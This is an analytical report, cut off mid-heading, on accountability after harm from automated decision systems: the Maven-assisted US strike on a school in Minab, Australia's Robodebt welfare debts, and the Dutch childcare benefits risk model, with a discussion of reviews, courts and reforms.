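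Both accounts may be true, but losing a note is a record-keeping failure, while ignoring a warning is a choice that somebody with authority may have encouraged. The workload was also growing, as officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays The Washington Post. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that staff cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists, which were already known to be out of date.

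### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to use computer vision to find objects in drone footage and other images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the project grew to combine data from drones, satellites, radar and text. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, shows this data on one screen.

In Iran, Maven helped plan strikes as well as display information. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said at a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined intelligence on enemy positions, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack it and with which munitions. Anthropic's language model Claude, which ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

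*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because many people can work at once and officials had been preparing targets in Iran for years. But the pace makes it much harder to check every file afresh, and former officials told O'Connor that the people working with these systems may be unable to keep up.

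### What AI contributed to the Minab strike

The public record shows that the US used Maven in the campaign and that the school had been separate from the base for about a decade, but not that Maven or Claude selected the school. By mid-October the Pentagon had not disclosed whether either system had proposed the target, who had approved it, or whether a warning had appeared for that building.

Everything more specific comes from unnamed officials, and they emphasise different causes. According to Futurism, officials told The New York Times in March that the strike was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the military had selected the target. According to Air Force Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had fed Maven outdated data that other people had curated. But in September, Bloomberg reported that officials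 involved in the internal review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline goes further than the findings.

These explanations are compatible, since trusting software too much is a human error, but they require different fixes. Updating the database would be enough if stale data was the only problem, but if analysts had stopped checking files because the software was faster, they would still miss the next error. The September account probably deserves more weight, because it draws on people involved in the review and came after months of investigation. In either case, "human error" is a poor explanation because it leaves unclear whether the fault lay with an analyst, a commander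 or whoever set the pace.

According to the preliminary finding, the coordinates for the Minab strike came from a database entry that misidentified a known building. If that is right, the strike had little to do with Maven's accuracy at identifying objects, which critics also cite and Air Force Times puts at roughly 60%.

### What the military knew and what it told the public

An official told AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site. Publicly, the military said it was looking into the reports. President Trump blamed Iran in early March, but Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) found that this contradicted several news organisations' analyses of the video evidence. On 9 March, Trump promised to accept the investigation's result (Al-Monitor, 2026).

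The preliminary finding leaked two days later. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators held the US responsible but did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general would lead a command investigation. He promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to FOX 5 DC's *Iran girls school bombing*.

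The general came from outside Central Command and submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Central Command, which had commissioned the investigation, then held on to the report. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". He would not confirm that the US was responsible, although he had matched the incident to an American strike. In June, Trump said that "mistakes are made", but also that he did not think the US had done it.

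Members of Congress tried to force publication. A draft Senate defence bill would restrict three quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further demands on 13 July, and 25 senators pressed Hegseth and Cooper in a letter that week.

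CNN reported the same month that the usual intelligence review had not taken place on time. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls it delayed, while Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays that nobody had ordered it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which traditionally does such analysis, had assessed damage to Iran's nuclear sites after an earlier war without being asked, and its conclusions undermined Trump's account. Its director later lost his job, which would give any successor a reason to wait for an order.

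In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime in Minab. It judged that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. Bloomberg published its account of preventable failures the same week. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's own report, which had been nearly finished for months, at least until after the 3 November midterm elections. Crust News, an outlet hostile to the administration, relays the October story.

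An investigation of more than 150 deaths can reasonably take longer than most, but complexity doesn't seem to explain a delay after the report was nearly finished. An election date has no bearing on whether the findings are correct. AP points out that in 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

AP describes the families as left without resolution. Iranian officials provided the death toll, the DNA results and the burial permits, and also used the dead for propaganda. Central Command is supposed to take reports of civilian harm online, but Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and reportedly detained people who tried to contact foreign media. A parent in Minab therefore had little practical chance of questioning either government.

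### What outsiders could reconstruct

Airwars has published the names of 157 people killed, with the ages of the children and their family ties. It does not accept any government's casualty list, including the Iranian prosecutor's, until independent sources support it. Its record still includes an earlier minimum of 152 and explains which names then lacked a second source. The Pentagon's public record had no comparable detail. As of 8 October, Airwars listed no deaths as conceded by US forces.

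AP added the sequence of events and the official's account of the analyst's discovery. Neither organisation had access to the site. AP relied on anonymous sources, including one Minab resident who passed on several families' stories. Airwars drew on many Iranian outlets under state control, so its near agreement with the prosecutor is weaker corroboration than it looks, though names, photographs and interviews with relatives are much harder to invent than a total.

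Outsiders established, without the Pentagon's help, who died and which weapon killed them, but not how the school was approved as a target, because the military holds the target file, the software logs and the names of the approvers.

### Maven's early use in Somalia

Secrecy about individual strikes also makes it hard to judge whether Maven makes war safer for civilians, as its supporters claim. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, published with The Intercept in November 2026, uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before Maven's algorithms reached a US base there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79.

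Most of that increase comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so a higher death rate accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but the first period had so few strikes that this difference could easily be due to chance.

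Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had also loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and had let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The analysis has no comparison group without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is correct, but a modest reduction could not have been detected from these data. Palantir maintains that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

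The secrecy limited what one survivor of an earlier attack could ask. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer, lost an arm, and two of his friends were killed. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so Barakat could not have asked about it when he challenged the decision.

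### Outside review and suspension

After Minab, Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation, and the UN mission conducted its own inquiry. A foreign body is independent of the Pentagon, but it cannot make officers testify or get into a classified database, and the US government can dismiss its findings. Congress has stronger powers, including control of the budget, but its members also face elections. The Pentagon chose a general from outside Central Command to investigate, who had some distance from the strike but no control over publication.

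A permanent review body with security clearance could see classified evidence and remain independent, particularly if the law set a deadline for an unclassified summary. The main objection is that outsiders may lack military expertise or expose sources, but the members could be former officers. It is harder to answer the objection that commanders would become too cautious if outsiders might second-guess them. The review is meant to make commanders somewhat more cautious, but hesitation in a war can also get people killed.

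A stricter measure would suspend an AI targeting system after grave harm until someone had established its role. This would prevent repeated errors if the software was at fault. But if the fault lay in the database, staff without Maven could still strike the wrong building, and they would lose a tool that also tracks enemy forces. Automatic suspension would also give commanders a reason not to find that civilians had died, and an enemy a reason to fake such deaths. Treaty talks offer little help for now, because the definition of autonomous weapons under discussion at the UN in November 2026 covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which leaves out Maven.

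A narrower rule would avoid much of this. When the intelligence on a fixed site is older than a set age, the military could bar strikes on it until an analyst has looked at recent images and searched public records. In Minab, that search would have found the school's website. The rule would slow the first day of a war, when surprise matters most, and it would need analysts to do the checks. But it would turn a warning that staff could ignore into a condition for approval. The parents in Minab had no way of knowing how old the file on their children's school was, so someone outside the command would still have to verify that officers had followed the rule.

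## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Unlike the families in Minab, people who received a Robodebt letter knew which agency had decided against them, could ask it to look again, and could then appeal to an independent tribunal for free. Those who reached the tribunal usually won. Even so, the scheme ran from a pilot in 2015 until June 2020. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that it raised 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

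Terry Carney is a law professor who sat on the tribunal and ruled against Robodebt in 2017, so he is partly assessing how the government treated his own decisions. His totals come from a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the commission reported.

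### How averaging creates a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients with part-time or casual work report their earnings to Centrelink, the payment agency then run by the Department of Human Services. Employers, by contrast, report a total to the tax office for a whole period of employment. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

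Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads that over 26 fortnights, which assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight in which the person truthfully reported none.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit to A$150, so the person appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee" because it assumed the recipient was at fault, which brings the bill to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates their income while they had the job, but they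 claimed no benefits then, so this doesn't reduce the false debt.

Averaging is accurate for someone with the same pay all year, but not for casual workers, students and people who move in and out of jobs, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year. Carney notes that the government's own data already contradicted the assumption of steady income.

The law did not allow the method either. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department could use averaging to work out a person's fortnightly income only as a last resort, in very rare cases, and that it never had a justification for the recovery fee. Emilios Kyrou, a judge, headed the tribunal when he gave this account.

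The government already compared tax and benefit records before Robodebt. Compliance officers picked out the files with the largest discrepancies, often asked the recipient and the employer for more information, and raised about 20,000 debts a year. Robodebt removed the officers from most cases and, according to Carney, raised 20,000 debts a week. It cannot have kept up that pace for long, because its 794,000 debts over four years average fewer than 4,000 a week, but even that is about ten times the old rate.

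### From the letter to the tribunal

| Stage | Who decided | What they had to go on | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or online notice | Mostly software | Averaged tax data and whatever the recipient sent in | Whether a debt arose, and how large |
| Reassessment | The original decision-maker | The department's file and any new evidence | That person's debt |
| Formal internal review | An authorised review officer | The department's file and any new evidence | That person's debt |
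| Administrative Appeals Tribunal, first tier | A tribunal member | The file, the recipient's evidence and any written submissions from the department | That person's debt, in an unpublished decision |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal, second tier | The tribunal's General Division | Evidence and argument from both sides | That person's debt, usually in a published decision |

Recipients got an income figure and had to explain why it differed from what they had reported. If they did not reply, or the department found the reply unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment. This reversed the burden of proof, because the department should have had to show that a debt existed. Recipients instead had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from a job they had left long ago.

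The department also kept the details of its method secret. By February 2017, some recipients who won at the tribunal knew that a crude form of automation had produced their debts, and by March 2018 anyone who followed the news could have known this. But even the experienced barrister who later challenged the scheme in court did not know exactly how it worked.

Meanwhile the department could collect the money, and it did so by deducting from current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne.

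Anyone who disputed a debt had to go through two internal reviews. The department insisted that the original decision-maker reconsider the case, although no law required this. The law then required a review by an authorised review officer before the tribunal would accept an appeal. The department aims to complete this second review within 49 days, but it can take much longer.

Review officers could cancel a debt, but their department thought it could rely on tax data when it could not contact an employer. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that in hindsight this was "a flawed assumption" (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023). She also admitted that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Reviewers who share the assumption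 behind a decision can correct the arithmetic or accept a previously missing payslip, but they are unlikely to question the method.

Some people never reached the tribunal. They could go there only after the department had made a formal decision, and Carney reports that the department deliberately refused or delayed making one. Without one, they could keep arguing with the department or give up.

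Nobody knows how many people lost an internal review and stopped there, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its records. To find the cases that had reached the tribunal, officials later had to search files by hand for suspiciously even fortnightly earnings. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible. The department therefore could not have calculated how often its own reviews overturned Robodebt decisions, or judged whether the reviews worked.

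The first tier of the tribunal was much better because it gave recipients who reached it a hearing, a decision-maker from outside the department, and a remedy if they won. Hearings were informal and private, and usually only the recipient attended. The member could reconsider the facts and the law and replace the department's decision with a new one.

### Why losing cases did not stop the scheme

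Kyrou cites the Royal Commission's count of first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. In 431 decisions, the tribunal did not accept that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. Shorten instead gives 424 adverse decisions in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, and Carney refers to around 210 that found the scheme unlawful, which may be a narrower category.

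By the Royal Commission's figures, the department lost about 79% of these cases. But Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Even if all 431 adverse decisions concerned Robodebt, the tribunal corrected only about one false debt in 1,800. The high overturn rate was evidence of serious problems with the scheme, but the appeals left nearly all the errors uncorrected.

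The tribunal had identified the underlying problem by March 2017, when Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. Before deciding, he had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

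When the department lost at the tribunal, it cancelled the debt but continued to average other people's incomes. It could do so because first-tier decisions were private. The next recipient could not cite them, and other tribunal members might not know of them. Second-tier decisions were usually public, but recipients who had won at the first tier had no reason to appeal, and the department never appealed those cases.

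In May 2018 the department was advised internally not to appeal one decision because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Royal Commission found that the department had avoided appeals for this reason.

The department argued that it had no grounds to appeal the adverse decisions, because its lawyers had reviewed them and found no legal errors. It also argued that it could reject the decisions' reasoning, because tribunal members did not all agree. These arguments are hard to reconcile. If the decisions contained no legal error, the department should have changed its method, and if it thought they were wrong, it should have asked the second tier to settle the disagreement. Kyrou adds that the government's duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal in later cases about Carney's ruling.

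The head of the department had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head about the adverse ones.

### Lawyers, the Ombudsman and the Federal Court

Government lawyers had spotted the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time. Kyrou describes an in-house opinion from December 2014 that came to the same conclusion. The government went ahead without changing the law. The advice was correct, but the lawyers could not stop the scheme, and the people who later received debts did not know the advice existed.

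The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, began an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017. The inquiry could have exposed the scheme's illegality, but its report left out the office's own doubts about whether the scheme was lawful. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's office had left strong powers unused because of a culture of "keeping in with government". It later emerged that an official had also misled the office. An outside body can therefore fail both because it is misled and because it does not pursue its own doubts.

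Parliament also failed to find the legal flaw because its committees lacked the staff and expert submissions they needed. Ministers deflected the #NotMyDebt social media campaign.

The Federal Court finally ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases there. In November 2019 the court declared the debt in one of them, *Amato v Commonwealth*, unlawful. The department had no evidence capable of proving the debt, which made its decision "irrational" in the legal sense. The government consented to the orders rather than defend averaging at a trial.

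The tribunal and the government's lawyers had already worked out everything the court knew about averaging. The court succeeded because the department could not keep the result private or limit it to one person. Internal reviewers mostly asked whether a debt was correct under the department's method, while the court had to consider whether the law permitted the method at all, and the answer applied to every averaged debt. The recipient could also take the case to court without waiting for the department to appeal.

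Going to court was slow and depended on legal aid. Carney contrasts this with a 1977 case about unemployment payments for school leavers, in which Australia's High Court made a similar ruling within months. He also points out that the courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law, so a scheme that was lawful but full of factual errors might have survived. Judges do not always side with claimants. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the highest administrative court backed the authorities' harsh approach for years.

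### Compensation and the corruption findings

The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. People affected by the scheme also won compensation in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, and then appealed because they considered it inadequate. A second settlement, announced in September 2025, added A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Shared equally among all 526,000 people, that would be about A$900 each. Carney puts the total cost to the government at A$2.4 billion.

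Consequences for individual officials took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided not to investigate. ACOSS (2025), an advocacy group for people on low incomes, reports that the NACC reconsidered after its inspector recommended a review of that decision. The NACC began its investigation in April 2025 and heard from more than 40 witnesses.

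The NACC published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both intentionally misled people whose job was to check the scheme. Mark Withnell misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

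The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister. The NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It concluded that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts cannot use key admissions witnesses made during the investigation. This legal explanation is reasonable, but it leaves a public finding as the main consequence nearly nine years after officials misled the Ombudsman. De Somerville, who had lost A$11,500, was not surprised by the outcome.

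### What has changed at the tribunal

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The government accepted 56 of them fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It rejected the other, which would have ended the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. If only Cabinet papers explained how a future scheme worked, the people affected still could not obtain those papers through such a request.

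The tribunal reforms have gone furthest. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024. The new tribunal must publish any decision that its president believes reaches an important legal conclusion or could have major effects on federal policy or administration. It can compel a department to attend a hearing. A panel of senior members can issue guidance decisions, which other members must consider in similar cases.

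The tribunal's leaders must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, a body that monitors how the government makes and reviews decisions. The previous government withdrew the council's funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also contained Robodebt.

Kyrou is confident that these measures would together prevent another Robodebt. He thinks that if they had been in force, the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. In his view, its leaders would have noticed Carney's ruling, sent the next similar case to the senior panel, made the department attend and published the result. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision in a particular case by offering to settle.

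Kyrou's argument is good because every averaged debt had the same flaw, so one public and influential ruling might have been enough even if few people appealed. The argument is less convincing for errors that affect small groups or that recipients cannot recognise. Kyrou was also describing powers that his own institution was about to receive and that nobody had yet used.

By the end of July 2025, the tribunal had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier decisions on social security, Carney reports. That was roughly 2% of the 4,358 social security cases it had finalised by the end of June. Publishing so few could be right, since most cases raise no wider issue, but outsiders have to trust the tribunal's selection. Second-tier hearings on social security are also no longer public, which removes an older safeguard.

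An early test involved a different error, in which Centrelink's computers had assigned people's earnings to the wrong fortnights, producing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. After a senior tribunal panel ruled on the problem in 2024, officials suspended debt recovery reasonably quickly, which they had not done after the Robodebt rulings. The tribunal then made its first referral to the Administrative Review Council, which declined in March 2025 to investigate.

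Parliament has also required departments to help the Ombudsman and given the office wider access to their records. These changes address the false account the office received in 2017 better than they address its own reluctance to publish doubts. The NACC thinks the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it found. This is a narrower claim than that they would prevent another unlawful scheme.

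### What has changed for automated decisions

Progress on automation has been slower. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. It said that people affected by a decision should have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

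The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists both recommendations as accepted but "ongoing". BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 update still described important parts of this work as ongoing. BTW Media adds that "implemented" means only that the government completed an action by its own definition, and does not show that a safeguard would catch the next unlawful rule.

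The government describes more progress in how the agency treats people. In the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, the outgoing minister for government services said that humans were "back at the centre" of the system. The agency, now called Services Australia, had a new program for managing debts and had hired outside experts to oversee its reforms. It has also published a statement on its use of automation and AI, but Carney objects that the statement identifies only the types of work for which the agency may use them.

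From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies if they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people, but they will not have to explain how the systems work. Under this rule, a Robodebt recipient would have learned that a computer was involved, but not that it had averaged their income.

In late 2024 the government consulted on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting who would monitor and enforce the rules. In July 2026 the government promised a framework, led by the attorney-general. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep humans accountable for them. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency)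 Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the bill's second reading began the day she introduced it, and records no progress since.

Chaney (2026) argues in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that staff have little ability to override new automated tools in aged care and disability support. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some automated decisions can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, people affected by those decisions have a weaker remedy than Robodebt recipients had, because the old tribunal could replace a decision with its own.

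Carney thinks the reforms have restored good ways to correct individual errors but do too little about systems that harm many people quickly. Because so few people appeal, he wants a regulator with enforcement powers to look for harm without waiting for complaints. He also wants the public to have an unqualified right to see welfare algorithms, even those that private companies supply.

The regulator is the stronger proposal because it would help people who never learn that they have a case. Full disclosure would help experts and lawyers more than most recipients. It might also lead some suppliers to refuse to sell to the government, as Carney accepts. He would then have the government build its own systems, even at a higher price.

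A second automated welfare scheme supports his argument for active monitoring. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who do not meet conditions such as keeping in contact with their employment service. In April 2022 the law changed to let officials decide whether to cancel payments for some breaches, but the department's system kept cancelling them automatically. The tribunal did not detect the problem or refer it to anyone. The Ombudsman criticised the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for waiting ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem.

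Some of the most severe penalties were due to resume on 26 October 2026. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training, while welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. The department has promised that public servants will always be "involved" in these sanctions. By Wagner's criteria, their involvement is a safeguard only if they can realistically refuse to impose a penalty.

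## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefit could object to the office that paid it and then appeal to independent judges. But until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court held that a parent who had made a small error could have to repay the entire benefit, whereas the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals usually ruled for the people who reached it. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

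The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and about 583,000 households received it in 2020. The benefits office, then a division of the tax authority, paid parents in advance, checked many claims only later and reclaimed whatever it considered overpaid. From 2011 it focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of pressure from politicians. That pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

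### How the risk model selected claims

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020, describes a risk classification model that the benefits office had used since 2013. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month the model gave every new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1. Most applications then received formal decisions automatically, and caseworkers checked the riskiest by hand. An employee told the authority that caseworkers checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, while the office wrote that it checked all applications above 0.8 and some below that.

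One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the office's director, being non-Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The authority found records of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the earlier training.

Nationality has some relevance to a claim, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it rated a foreign parent with a valid permit as a higher risk than an otherwise identical Dutch parent. The authority concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. By then the office had removed the nationality indicator, but only because it no longer improved the predictions. An internal check of accuracy would have kept the indicator for as long as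 it was predictive, even though it was discriminatory.

The caseworker could not see which indicators had raised a score, so they could not tell the parent why the office had picked their claim. This fails Wagner's test that a reviewer needs all the relevant information. The caseworker did still assess the claim afresh, often by asking the parent for documents, and payment could stop in the meantime. The office's stated aim of finding errors early, before parents had built up large debts, was reasonable.

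The office also had an anti-fraud team, set up in 2013, which looked for childcare businesses that might be organising fraud. The team worked from tips, such as those from the police, and then requested data on the parents who used a suspected business, including their nationality and any second nationality. It sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores, but according to the tax authority it did not use the model to choose its cases.

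### Full repayment and the "gross negligence" label

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office decided that they had no right to any benefit for that year.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state covers 90% of it. The parent receives €10,800 and owes the remaining €1,200, but can prove paying only €900 of that. Under a proportionate rule, €11,700 of costs would count and the benefit would be €10,530, so the parent would repay €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,800, 36 times the missing €300.

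The office could also label a parent's conduct "intent or gross negligence". The full repayment rule produced large debts, and officials often inferred intent or gross negligence from the size of the debt, without evidence of what the parent had meant to do. Parents given this label could not get the usual payment plan, which was based on what a family could afford, and the office would not cooperate in restructuring their debts.

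| Harm | Main cause | Part played by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and late payments for individual applicants | The model's ranking and the caseworker's requests | Direct, and greater for non-Dutch parents |
| Benefit stopped for many parents at one childcare business | Decisions by the anti-fraud team | Scores sometimes added background information |
| Repayment of a whole year's benefit | The office's reading of the law, which the court upheld | Indirect, through the choice of who had to produce receipts |
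| No affordable payment plan | The label that officials applied | Indirect at most |

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes discrimination as central to the model's design. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) acknowledges that the model was a small but important part of the scandal. Both descriptions are fair, because the model made some families more likely to be checked, while the rule and the label determined how much a failed check cost them. Removing the nationality indicator from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent with one missing receipt could still have lost everything.

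### What happened to an objection

The best-known group of objections came from parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The office stopped their benefit in 2014 because it suspected the agency of fraud. Parents sent in contracts and receipts, but the office often called the evidence insufficient without explaining what was missing. The same office handled objections and regularly exceeded the legal time limit. Parents who went to court could not be sure that the judge had the whole file, because the office sometimes left documents out.

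Sandra Palmen, then a legal specialist at the office and now the state secretary in charge of compensating the people affected, wrote an internal memo about the Eindhoven case in March 2017. She concluded that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in October 2020. As with the early legal advice on Robodebt, someone inside the organisation had found the error, but the people affected did not know about her conclusion and could not use it in court.

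The National Ombudsman also looked into the Eindhoven case and concluded in 2017 that the office had been disproportionately harsh. This finding was public, but an ombudsman cannot overturn a decision.

The data protection authority had more power but received false information. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the office's director admitted these answers were wrong or incomplete. The benefits system still held a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens in January 2020. An employee had also deleted his searches on nationality, citing privacy law, so the regulator could not establish how often he had run them. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled it several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte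 tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

When parents finally received their files in December 2019, many pages were completely blacked out. The office had to protect information about other people, but parents could not use those pages to answer the accusations against them.

### The court that upheld the rule

For years the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for disputes over benefits, accepted the office's view that the law required full repayment, regardless of how small the error was or how repayment would affect the family.

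On 23 October 2019 the court changed its position. It ruled that the office could base the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid and had to weigh the consequences before reclaiming money. Parliament had not changed the relevant wording in the meantime. In 2021 the court published a review of its own rulings and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

The Dutch case is a serious problem for the view that outside review is enough. The country's highest administrative court was independent and its judgments were public and final, features that Robodebt's first-tier tribunal lacked. But an outside reviewer corrects only what it recognises as an error, and the court shared the tax office's interpretation of the law. Its authority then made the error harder to remove, because caseworkers could cite the court when demanding full repayment, and lower judges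 could cite it when rejecting appeals.

In the court's defence, Parliament had written a strict law and demanded tough enforcement, and judges should not rewrite a statute because they dislike its results. But the court changed course without a new statute, which makes this defence less convincing. Courts also see one case at a time, so a judge with a single incomplete file may reasonably think that the parent was careless. Someone with 200 similar files would start to question what the office was doing.

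Outside review is still necessary, since the internal objections did even less to stop the practice than outside review did. But a court needs to be able to consider whether a penalty is proportionate, and someone else needs to look for patterns across cases.

### Who broke the pattern

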